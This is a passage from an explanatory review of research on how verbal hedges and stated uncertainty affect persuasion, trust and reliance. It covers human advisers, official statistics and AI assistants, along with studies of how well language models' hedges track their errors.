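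The drop after "I guess" is too large to be chance. The evidence that "I believe" causes no drop is weaker. Each experiment had 111 people in three groups, about 37 per group, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is around 22 percentage points. A 15-point drop after "I believe" could have gone undetected. The gap between "Looks to me like" and "Looks like" was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

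A larger experiment supports both distinctions, though it had no unhedged version for comparison. In it, 400 people imagined shopping for a product, such as a blender, and read one person's opinion of it. On a seven-point scale combining liking with willingness to buy, "arguably" and "I'd argue" averaged 4.91, while "it feels like" and "it feels to me like" averaged 4.25. Versions with a first-person pronoun averaged 4.86, and those without averaged 4.38. People also thought the speaker was more confident after reading the more persuasive wordings. Oba and Berger conclude that perceived confidence causes the difference, and their statistical model is consistent with this. But the same people gave both ratings within a minute or so, and someone who liked the product for another reason might also have rated the speaker as more confident.

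A Bayesian listener should be moved less by "I guess" than by "I believe", because "I guess" suggests weaker evidence. It is harder to see why "I'd argue" should persuade more than "arguably" when someone recommends a blender, since neither phrase is better evidence of the blender's quality. Oba and Berger argue that people who attach themselves to a claim seem willing to stand behind it. A person who recommends a bad blender may lose some standing with friends. An AI that writes "I'd argue" has no such stake, so readers may have less reason to treat the "I" as a commitment.

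### Whether doubt helps an expert

If people expect experts to be sure of themselves, an expert who admits doubt may surprise them into paying attention. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) proposed a similar explanation and found, across three experiments, that non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty and experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty. If the same holds for AI, hedging would make its answers more persuasive to people who regard it as an expert.

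The effect did not replicate in a larger test. In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated the second of the three experiments, which used a restaurant recommendation, in a preregistered study of 1,018 people. Certainty helped experts by d = 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.52. A negative figure would have meant that doubt helped experts, but the whole interval is positive. Certainty helped non-experts by d = 0.10, which could be chance. The reason given for the certainty or doubt did not change the result. Overall, certainty raised persuasion by an estimated d = 0.25.

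Oba and Berger's results also suggest that weak hedges reduce experts' persuasiveness more than novices'. In one experiment, 527 people read an opinion of a used car from either a trusted mechanic or someone who knew little about cars. The mechanic was more persuasive with "almost certainly, this car is in good shape" than with "it feels like this car is in good shape" (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7). For the novice, the two wordings were about equally persuasive (3.64 and 3.68). In another experiment, an experienced waiter gained 0.84 points by saying "I feel like" instead of "it feels like" about a dish, while a new waiter gained 0.33.

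Bayes' rule predicts that expressing doubt will reduce an expert's influence more than a novice's. A mechanic's doubt about a car is real evidence, but the confidence of someone who knows nothing about cars isn't, so losing that confidence shouldn't change anyone's mind. Hedges should therefore reduce the influence of AI answers more as people come to see the systems as competent. The idea that doubt makes experts more persuasive has one failed replication and two consistent experiments against it, so it gives little reason to expect hedging to make an AI answer more persuasive.

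### Doubtful advisers and uncertain advice

People react very differently to "I'm not sure, but the Cubs will win" and "the Cubs have a 57% chance of winning", though both admit uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. Many of the events were same-day basketball and baseball games. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but". Separately, some gave flat predictions, while others gave probabilities or score ranges, or said that one team was "more likely" to win.

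People rated advisers lower for saying they were not sure, but not for giving uncertain advice. According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economics blog post that breaks down the results by wording, participants rated "there is a 57% chance" above a flat prediction and "I am 57% confident" about the same as a flat prediction. They were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice when they made their own forecasts for money. When participants had to choose between an adviser who gave an approximate probability and one who gave a flat prediction, they chose the second adviser they saw 82.4% of the time if that adviser gave the probability and 16.2% of the time if that adviser gave the flat prediction.

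Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes that people did object when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably". This exception matters for AI because "probably" is one of the most common hedges. Vagueness can't fully explain the objection, since people didn't object to "the Cubs are more likely to win", which is just as vague. Perhaps people read "the Cubs will probably win" as a flat prediction that the adviser has partly withdrawn, and "more likely" as a firm statement about the odds. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

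These findings are compatible with Price and Stone's, despite the apparent conflict, because the two teams compared different things. Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with more extreme ones, and people preferred the extreme ones. Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with predictions stated as certain, and one of their studies found that people liked the uncertain advice better, relative to certain advice, when its probability was higher. People could prefer a forecast of 90% to one of 60% and, without contradiction, still distrust anyone who claims to know the result of a baseball game.

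That distrust probably depends on the subject. People know that the better team sometimes loses, so a prediction stated as certain claims more than anyone can know. Palmeira and Heath's reflective thinkers stopped penalising high confidence once the situation seemed close to certain. A competent adviser could know the answer to a question about a drug interaction or a tax deadline, so giving a probability may make the adviser look ignorant. Gaertig and Simmons' results are therefore better evidence for AI forecasts and advice about the future than for answers about settled facts.

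The contrast between a doubtful adviser and uncertain advice may also explain another disagreement. Oba and Berger found that first-person wording made a hedge less damaging to persuasion. Yet Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, found that people more readily accepted a decision-maker's uncertainty about an outcome when it was worded "it is uncertain" rather than "I am uncertain". The pronoun in "I'd argue this would be an excellent blender" ties the speaker to the claim, while in "I am uncertain" it ties the speaker to the doubt. If this difference explains the findings, "I think you should repair it" should work better than "I'm not sure, but you should repair it", although both are first-person hedges. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because Oba and Berger measured persuasion, while Løhre and Teigen measured acceptance of a decision-maker's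 uncertainty.

### Numbers and vague warnings

People who publish official statistics face a similar problem, because they know the figures are inexact. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

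| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Estimate only | With a range | With a vague warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The vague warning cut trust in the number by d = 0.75, a large effect for one sentence. The range did not significantly change trust in the number or the writers, although readers noticed that it made the number less certain. A plausible reason is that a range limits how far off the number could be. Readers who are told that unemployment could be 5% higher or lower can see that the estimate is still useful, but those told only that it could be "somewhat" different have to guess the size of the error.

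The second experiment complicates that explanation. Van der Bles and colleagues changed "somewhat" to "slightly" for some people and "a lot" for others, and halved or doubled the width of the range. These changes didn't affect how uncertain people thought the number was. If readers were imagining the size of the error, "slightly" should have reassured them. They may instead have reacted mainly to being warned at all. The vague warning again reduced trust in the number, but the experiment did not find that it reduced trust in the writers.

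The main result holds outside Britain too. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people in 12 countries the estimate that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 would need hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. Saying that the estimate was uncertain, without quantifying the uncertainty, could reduce both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, ranges also had minimal effects on trust in projections of future deaths.

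Kerr and colleagues' review of earlier work shows that mild wording can be harmless too. Words such as "estimated" and "around" did not affect trust in a number or its source. Telling people that an estimate of national income was likely to be revised as new information arrived did not reduce their trust in the source either. Unlike a bare warning, that caveat explained the doubt in a way that did not reflect badly on the statisticians.

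A finding that giving a range has "no effect on trust" can be an average of readers who react in opposite ways. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, describes earlier studies of health risks in which 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast-cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust, while women in the more-educated groups were more accepting of it.

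Trust is also only a step towards following advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, directly measured whether people followed advice in 12 studies with 17,615 people. Most of the advice came from a statistical model, so these experiments are the closest here to AI advice, although the model only produced numbers. In the typical study, people forecast the total scores of several football games, saw the model's forecasts and chose whether to submit their own or the model's for a cash bonus. Half saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. The other half also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60.

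In the largest of these studies, people chose the model's forecast 30.4% of the time without the range and 33.1% with it. The effect was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies and statistically significant in seven. It was usually a small increase of about 3 percentage points, whereas the confidence heuristic predicts a decrease. The range apparently made the model's forecasts more convincing regardless of their quality. When some participants received random advice, the range made them more likely to follow it by about as much as it did for participants who received good advice.

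Bayes' rule allows a range to raise or lower influence, depending on what people had assumed before they saw it. Suppose a fan's own forecasts typically miss by 13 points, as measured by the standard deviation, and that the fan's errors and the model's are independent. The best weight of advice is then

(fan's error)² / ((fan's error)² + (model's error)²)

A 75% range of 15 points either way also implies a typical error of about 13 points, so the right weight for the model's forecast is 0.5. A fan who had assumed a typical error of 20 points would have given the forecast a weight of 0.30, so seeing the range increases its influence. A fan who had assumed 8 points would have given it 0.73, so seeing the range reduces its influence. Gaertig and Simmons suggest another possible reason for the gain: people whose own forecast falls outside the range can see that their forecast is probably unreasonable.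 Both explanations depend on the range adding information, and a caveat like "could be somewhat higher or lower" adds very little.

### What these accounts predict for an AI

The accounts make different predictions about AI answers, and experiments could tell them apart.

| Account | Prediction for an AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | People discount hedged answers according to how often such answers have been wrong, and learn to ignore a hedge that appears on every answer | People with good feedback go on discounting a hedge that appears on every answer |
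| Confidence heuristic | Any wording that makes the AI sound less sure reduces belief, even when its answers are reliable | A stated 60% chance is as persuasive as a flat verdict |
| Doubt helps experts | A hedge makes the answer more persuasive if people regard the AI as an expert | The hedge costs an expert AI as much as a novice one, or more |
| People dislike unsure advisers, not uncertain advice | "I'm not sure, but" reduces influence, while a stated probability does not | Both reduce influence equally |
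| Vague doubt costs more than measured doubt | "This could be wrong" reduces trust in an answer more than a range does | A range reduces trust just as much |

The human evidence favours the last two rows, at least for forecasts and statistics. It also supports a weaker version of the confidence heuristic, in which sounding unsure weakens a conclusion but giving honest odds need not. The expert account has the least support. Bayes' rule is the hardest to judge from these experiments, because few of them gave people enough experience of an adviser to learn how informative the adviser's hedges were. Rude (2023) suggested in a talk that the conflicting findings on experts' credibility might depend on the kind of uncertainty people perceive, such as whether the expert lacks knowledge or the event is unpredictable. That would fit the sports results, and it implies that "the repair cost varies a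 lot between garages" should damage an AI's credibility less than "I don't know much about repair costs".

An AI differs from the people in these experiments in ways that could change the results. One person may read hundreds of answers from the same assistant, enough to learn how often it is right when it says "probably", if the answers can be checked. Users may also attribute its hedges to company policy, since many of its answers contain similar ones. They would then give them little weight and keep the conclusion, which is reasonable if the assistant hedges everything but a mistake if it hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

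## Do people agree less with an AI that sounds unsure?

People generally agree less with an AI that sounds unsure, though the effect is moderate. In the two most direct experiments, hedging removed roughly a quarter to a third of an AI answer's influence. Few other researchers have tested this. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, covers only three papers on how AI systems communicate certainty, with an average of 151 participants.

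### Hedged, neutral and emphatic answers

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues showed 304 American adults 24 statements each. Half were factual claims and half were opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 100 on a slider that skipped the midpoint, read an AI's response and rated the statement again.

A language model wrote the neutral responses without being asked for any particular tone. The team then had the model rewrite each one in a hedged tone, with phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "It is not clear", and in an emphatic tone, with phrases such as "Undoubtedly" and "I can confidently say". Each tone came in a brief form with one source and one key fact, and a detailed form with at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. Every participant saw all six combinations.

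| | Hedged | Neutral | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief shift, in points | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Influence people thought the AI had on them, 0 to 100 | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
| Ratings that moved away from the AI's side | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Cases where people misread the AI's side | 10.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |

Neutral answers moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's side, and hedged answers moved them 5 points less, a reduction of about 32%. The study had no group that saw no answer, so these shifts may include some drift from rating the statement twice. If people would have drifted 2 points towards the AI's side anyway, hedging reduced the effect of the answer by 37% (5/13.6), and if they would have drifted 2 points the other way, by 28% (5/17.6).

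In the team's statistical model, neutral wording also roughly doubled the odds that people switched sides, compared with hedged wording. Emphatic wording did not significantly raise those odds, although it shifted beliefs more than hedging did.

Supporting detail made up for almost two-thirds of the belief shift that brief answers lost by hedging. Among brief answers, neutral wording shifted belief by an estimated 5.8 points more than hedged wording. Among hedged answers, extra sources, facts and statistics added 3.7 points. Tone had the most effect on people whose first rating was near the middle of the scale.

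Confusion about the AI's position doesn't seem to explain the loss, since people misread the AI's side about equally often in all three tones. Rejection may explain part of it, because people moved away from the AI's side most often after hedged answers. After emphatic answers, Wu and colleagues count 425 such moves out of 2,432 answers (eight for each of 304 people), or 17.5%. They give the rate as 45.1%, which must be an error, because it would also raise the rate across all three tones to about 28%, and they report 19.3%.

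Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the 32%. One of the hedging phrases was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which comes close to withholding a verdict. Answers like that may account for some of the loss, and an ordinary "probably" might reduce belief shift less. The AI was also right about every factual claim, so hedging on those claims left people further from the truth than unhedged answers would have, and the experiment can't show whether hedging protects people from wrong answers.

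### Why neutral wording can beat emphatic wording

Emphatic answers moved people 2.4 points less than neutral ones, which suggests that people don't simply believe whoever sounds surest. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the gap is only just statistically significant. It would be weak evidence alone, but two other experiments also favour plain wording.

In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a simulated AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. The medium-uncertainty answers were plain text with no expression of confidence. They produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the AI was accurate. This supports leaving out expressions of confidence, but doesn't show how a mild hedge such as "probably" would have done.

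The other experiment, in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), asked people whether they would rely on an AI's reply to a trivia question or look the answer up. People relied on replies with plain openings, such as "The answer is", even more than on replies with emphatic openings.

One likely reason is that a plain statement already sounds confident. In the small test of sample sentences described earlier, plain statements scored not far below "I'm positive that", so emphasis can add little. People may also already trust plain answers too much. UC Irvine (2025), announcing research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, reports that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are.

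This would explain why emphasis doesn't help, but not why it might do harm. Perhaps an emphatic phrase makes people think of the doubt it is meant to dispel. A mechanic who has seen worn brake pads says "you need new brakes". "I'm confident that you need new brakes" sounds more like a judgement that could be wrong, and a driver might wonder why the mechanic mentioned being confident.

Emphatic wording can also express more certainty than anyone could have. Half the statements in Wu and colleagues' experiment were opinions, and few readers would accept that a contested opinion is "undoubtedly" right. About 85% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so many of them may have distrusted such certainty, as Palmeira and Heath's more reflective participants did.

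Third, emphasis may affect people who agree with the AI differently from people who don't. Someone who already leans towards the AI's side may find "undoubtedly" reassuring, while an opponent may resent it and not change their mind. That would fit the finding that emphatic answers shifted beliefs more than hedged ones but didn't significantly increase how many people switched sides. But the published averages for each tone combine supporters and opponents, so they can't confirm this explanation.

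The comparison with neutral wording may also exaggerate the effect of hedging. The model wrote the neutral answers first, then rewrote them to make the hedged and emphatic versions. If rewriting made the text clumsier, it would have weakened both versions for reasons unrelated to confidence. Comparing hedged answers with emphatic ones avoids this problem, because the model rewrote both. In that comparison, hedging reduced influence by 2.6/13.2, or about 20%, which is less than the comparison with neutral wording suggests.

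### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The main earlier experiment, by Kim and colleagues, tested 404 people on eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were right. One group saw only plain answers. In two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so people couldn't use the hedges to tell which answers were wrong. A fourth group had no AI and mostly searched the internet.

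| | Plain answers only | Half with a first-person hedge | Half with an impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct on all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct where the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
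| Willingness to use the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Plain answers raised agreement by 22.5 percentage points over the group with no AI (80.9% vs. 58.4%). First-person hedges reduced this effect to 16.4 points (74.8% vs. 58.4%), a drop of 6.1 points, or about 27%. The drop was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so the true reduction could be anywhere from close to zero to about half. Impersonal hedges reduced the effect by about 15%, which could be chance.

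Both percentages average over hedged and unhedged answers, so they understate the effect of a hedge on the answer it is attached to. On hedged answers alone, agreement was 73.4% with the first-person wording and 70.9% with the impersonal wording. Compared with the group that saw only plain answers, those are losses of about 33% and 44%. They are close to the 32% from Wu and colleagues' experiment, although one study measured movement on a scale and the other measured matching answers.

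In these figures, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement with an answer at least as much as the first-person hedge did. This complicates the usual summary of the experiment, which is that first-person hedges reduce reliance and impersonal ones don't. The impersonal hedge had a smaller overall effect because, as described earlier, mixing in impersonal hedges made people agree more with the plain answers. First-person hedges did not have this effect. Overall agreement did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups.

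Only impersonal hedges made plain answers more convincing, possibly because people explained the two kinds of hedge differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). People who blame the question can take an unhedged answer as a sign that the question was easier, while people who blame the AI have reason to doubt its unhedged answers too. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system than either plain answers or impersonal hedges did.

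These results are consistent with Oba and Berger's finding that first-person hedges persuade better, because "I'm not sure" expresses the speaker's doubt rather than the speaker's advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to "I think you should repair it".

An AI can also be selective by sometimes giving no answer, and people's reactions to that seem to depend on how expert they feel. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them either always or selectively. The researchers told people about the selective policy but withheld advice at random, so the remaining advice was no better than usual. With the selective AI, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received, while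 those who didn't tended to accept less. The researchers think the first group benefited from not having to repeatedly weigh the AI's view against their own, while the second group missed help they wanted. Hedges might divide users similarly, but people still have to weigh a hedged answer, so hedging may not save them the same effort.

### Accuracy and checking

The group that saw first-person hedges got more questions right than the group that saw plain answers, 72.8% against 63.9%. The AI was wrong on half the questions, so following it less could help a lot. The improvement came from the questions the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points, and accuracy did not fall on the questions it got right. People who had no AI still did slightly better than either group.

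That second result makes hedging look better than it should. Kim and colleagues also compared individual answers. When the AI was right, people answered 92.9% of questions correctly if it didn't hedge and 89.2% if it used a first-person hedge. With impersonal hedges, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 83.1%. The group averages hide these losses because people accepted right answers without hedges especially often when they also saw hedged ones. The breakdown was exploratory and rests on four right answers and four wrong ones. The effect may be larger if hedges appear only on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34% when only those answers were hedged.

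Some people checked the answer themselves when the AI hedged. After a first-person hedge, participants reported basing their answer on their own internet search 34.1% of the time, compared with 23.0% after an unhedged answer in the same group. They reported using the AI's answer 57.4% of the time after a hedged answer, compared with 73.2% after an unhedged one. An impersonal hedge raised the time spent on a question from 1.84 to 2.23 minutes.

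Across whole groups, however, the evidence that hedging makes people check more is weak. About 27% of answers in the first-person group involved a search, compared with 19% in the group that saw only plain answers, but that difference could be chance. The differences in how often people clicked the AI's links could also be chance. Most people who read a hedged medical answer still didn't look it up, although they could use any source.

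### Studies that found smaller effects

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) nearly repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment, but showed the AI's uncertainty graphically instead of in words. They used eight medical questions adapted from the same collection, and the AI was again right on four. Some of the 192 participants saw a bar showing how uncertain the AI was about its whole answer. Others saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or text with the uncertain words shaded red.

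None of the displays reliably lowered agreement, and the red shading raised it. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers, and the diagram also made them less likely to check other sources. Perhaps the unshaded words in the red version looked safer by comparison, much as plain answers gained from being mixed with impersonally hedged ones. The displays depended on the model's own estimates, and the researchers note that current methods are often still overconfident about wrong answers. With about 48 people per group, the study could easily have missed a drop of 6 percentage points, which Kim and colleagues barely detected with groups twice that size.

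In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at roughly 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues also observed falls in confidence. Together, these results suggest that an AI that sounds unsure can leave people less sure of a decision even when they don't change it.

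The clearest contrary finding comes from *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The researchers showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short conversations with a medical chatbot about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Eight replies were meant to sound confident and seven tentative. Tone had little influence on what people thought of the advice, and they generally described the chatbot as confident either way. Accuracy mattered much more, with inaccurate advice lowering trust by about 2 points on a seven-point scale.

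This is weak evidence that hedges don't matter, because most participants didn't recognize the tentative replies as tentative. The contrast in wording was probably too slight. When Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI to write the conversations, their example of a confident reply began "This sounds like acid reflux", which many readers would consider a hedge. Each reply also appeared in only one tone, so differences in tone were mixed with differences in medical content, and everyone saw the conversations in the same order. Still, the study suggests that wording meant to sound cautious may not sound cautious to a patient, in which case it can't reduce overreliance.

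### Hedges in other languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. Rathi and colleagues also tested French, German and Japanese, recruiting 45 bilingual speakers of each who had advanced English. Each person was given 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?" They saw only the opening words of the AI's reply, for example "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Because the same people were tested in both languages, differences between individuals can't explain differences between English and the other language.

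| Language | Relied on replies with emphatic openings |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 78.9% |
| English | 66.3% |
| German | 61.9% |
| French | 54.5% |

Hedges had about the same effect in French and German as in English. People were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a Japanese "I think" is weaker evidence that the speaker has real doubts.

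The same habit of hedging could explain why emphatic openings were more effective in Japanese. If most people hedge, listeners may assume that a speaker who doesn't is unusually sure. Rathi and colleagues report differences for plain openings only in French and German, which counts against the explanation that people simply trusted the AI more in Japanese, since they should then have relied more on plain openings too. The result is harder to reconcile with Terranova and colleagues' finding that Japanese speakers gave lower values than others to the most confident expressions. But the two teams asked different questions, and a person can think an AI sounds less than certain and still decide not to look the answer up.

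Language models partly reproduce these habits. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to include an expression of confidence in every answer, 59% of the expressions it wrote in Japanese were hedges, while 96% of those in English were moderate or strong. A Japanese speaker would therefore see far more hedges than an English speaker but treat each one as less of a warning. The hedges also did not make up for the model's overconfidence. About 15% of its emphatic Japanese answers were wrong, compared with 11% in English, and people were more likely to rely on them.

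## Do hedges turn people away from wrong answers only?

In most experiments, hedges have turned people away from some right answers as well as wrong ones. The exception was when researchers already knew which answers were wrong and chose where to put the hedges.

| | With a hedge | Without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | People may reject or check it, which helps them | People may accept it, which harms them |
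| Right answer | People may reject it, which harms them | People may accept it, which helps them |

The overall effect depends on how many answers fall into each cell and on how people respond to them.

### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* compared the two kinds of placement directly. It used recordings of people solving puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Only the person could see the target pattern, and only the AI could see the 24 available pieces, many of which looked alike. The person described a piece, and the AI chose one, placed it and sent a short message about what it had done.

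The 210 participants, all living in the UK, read these exchanges from the person's side. They judged how likely the AI was to have placed the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose to carry on, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Their choices didn't change the recorded game, so "accepting" a placement here means choosing to carry on. The AI had placed the right piece about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions.

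| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI's own estimates were uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

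People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. The description helped a lot, even without a hedge, because people could compare it with the piece they had asked for.

In the third version, the researchers hedged 36 wrong placements and no right ones. The hedges cut acceptance of those 36 from 59% with the description alone to 34%. Acceptance of right placements fell by about 5 points, which could be chance. People who saw these hedges told right placements from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

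A real assistant can't hedge this way, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong. The fourth version used a signal that a real assistant could have. The researchers separately asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the model's estimates were spread over many pieces. Of these 42 hedges, 29 (69%) were on errors. They lowered acceptance of right placements (from 87% to 49%) more than wrong ones (from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance). The figure for hedged right placements comes from only 13 placements, but if both drops are accurate, the hedges led people to reject about as many right placements as wrong ones.

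The 69% is also close to what random hedging would have achieved, since about 64% of the placements were wrong. One reason is that the model's uncertainty was often low when it was wrong. When the researchers added more look-alike pieces, its error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but its uncertainty barely changed. It tended to favor one wrong piece instead of dividing its estimates among several, and hedges based on the model's uncertainty will miss these errors.

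### When a missing hedge sounds like a guarantee

People who notice that an assistant hedges some answers may assume the plain ones are correct. How often they are depends on how many of its errors the assistant hedges. Suppose it gets 20 answers in 100 wrong. If it hedges 15 of those errors and nothing else, 5 of the 85 plain answers are wrong, or about 6%. If it hedges only 5 of them, 15 of the 95 plain answers are wrong, or about 16%, not much better than the overall 20%. Someone who stops checking plain answers in the second case could accept more errors than if the assistant had never hedged.

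Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed more with unhedged answers when they were mixed with impersonally hedged ones. In the puzzle study, when hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the errors it failed to hedge, compared with 56% of the same placements when the conversation contained no hedging. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

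The researchers' own hedges had the opposite effect. Acceptance of the errors they left unhedged fell from 51% to 37%, and people also thought the AI sounded less confident in its unhedged messages. Seeing hedges next to descriptions that didn't match the request may have made people warier of the AI overall. A missing hedge therefore doesn't always reassure people, and the effect may depend on whether they attribute the hedges to hard questions or to a poor assistant.

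### How well models' hedges track their errors

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to. They gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Two raters marked each answer as right or wrong and recorded whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

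The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. About 44% of all the answers were wrong, so an unhedged answer was only slightly more likely to be right than the average answer. Someone given one wrong answer and one right answer, each picked at random, could tell from the wording alone which was wrong about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

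The models also did not clearly hedge more when they had to guess. Sadi and colleagues asked each question a second time with a necessary detail removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time, and guessed the rest of the time. Their guesses were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for answers to complete questions. They hedged 27% of the wrong guesses and 22% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

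These figures may understate hedging in everyday use. The researchers told the models to be concise, tested none of the leading commercial systems, and grouped "likely" with plain statements.

Particular hedges may give readers even less information. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the other answers did not contradict that sentence. They then averaged these scores for each hedge the model used.

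Different hedges had similar averages, and the average for the same hedge often changed from one set of questions to another. The models ranked hedges fairly consistently, but much of that consistency came from including sentences with no hedge in the ranking. Without those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one model, Qwen3-32B. For many models, whether there is a hedge may therefore be more informative than which hedge it is.

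Part of the problem is how models choose their words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of numerical predictions about events such as floods. The models had to describe each event's likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase for the same numbers, but they didn't reliably describe more probable events as more likely. Giving them the most likely value, instead of making them work it out, did not solve the problem. Most of these models were small, so the result may not hold for the best current ones.

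### What readers take "likely" to mean

Even a well-chosen word can mislead readers who give it a different meaning. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier studies in which people had assigned probabilities to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then had GPT-4o answer science questions using such phrases, and calculated which probability for each phrase best predicted whether the model's answers were right.

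| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value that best fitted GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |

The 0% for "likely" probably reflects a small number of answers, and the comparison covers only one older model and one set of questions. Still, a reader who took GPT-4o's "very likely" at face value would have trusted those answers far too much, while answers with "I think" were slightly more reliable than the phrase suggests.

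Readers also vary widely around the average. People have taken "possible" to mean a probability of anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). They also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A patient might therefore think a "possible" side effect is more likely if it is dangerous than if it is mild, even if both are equally common.

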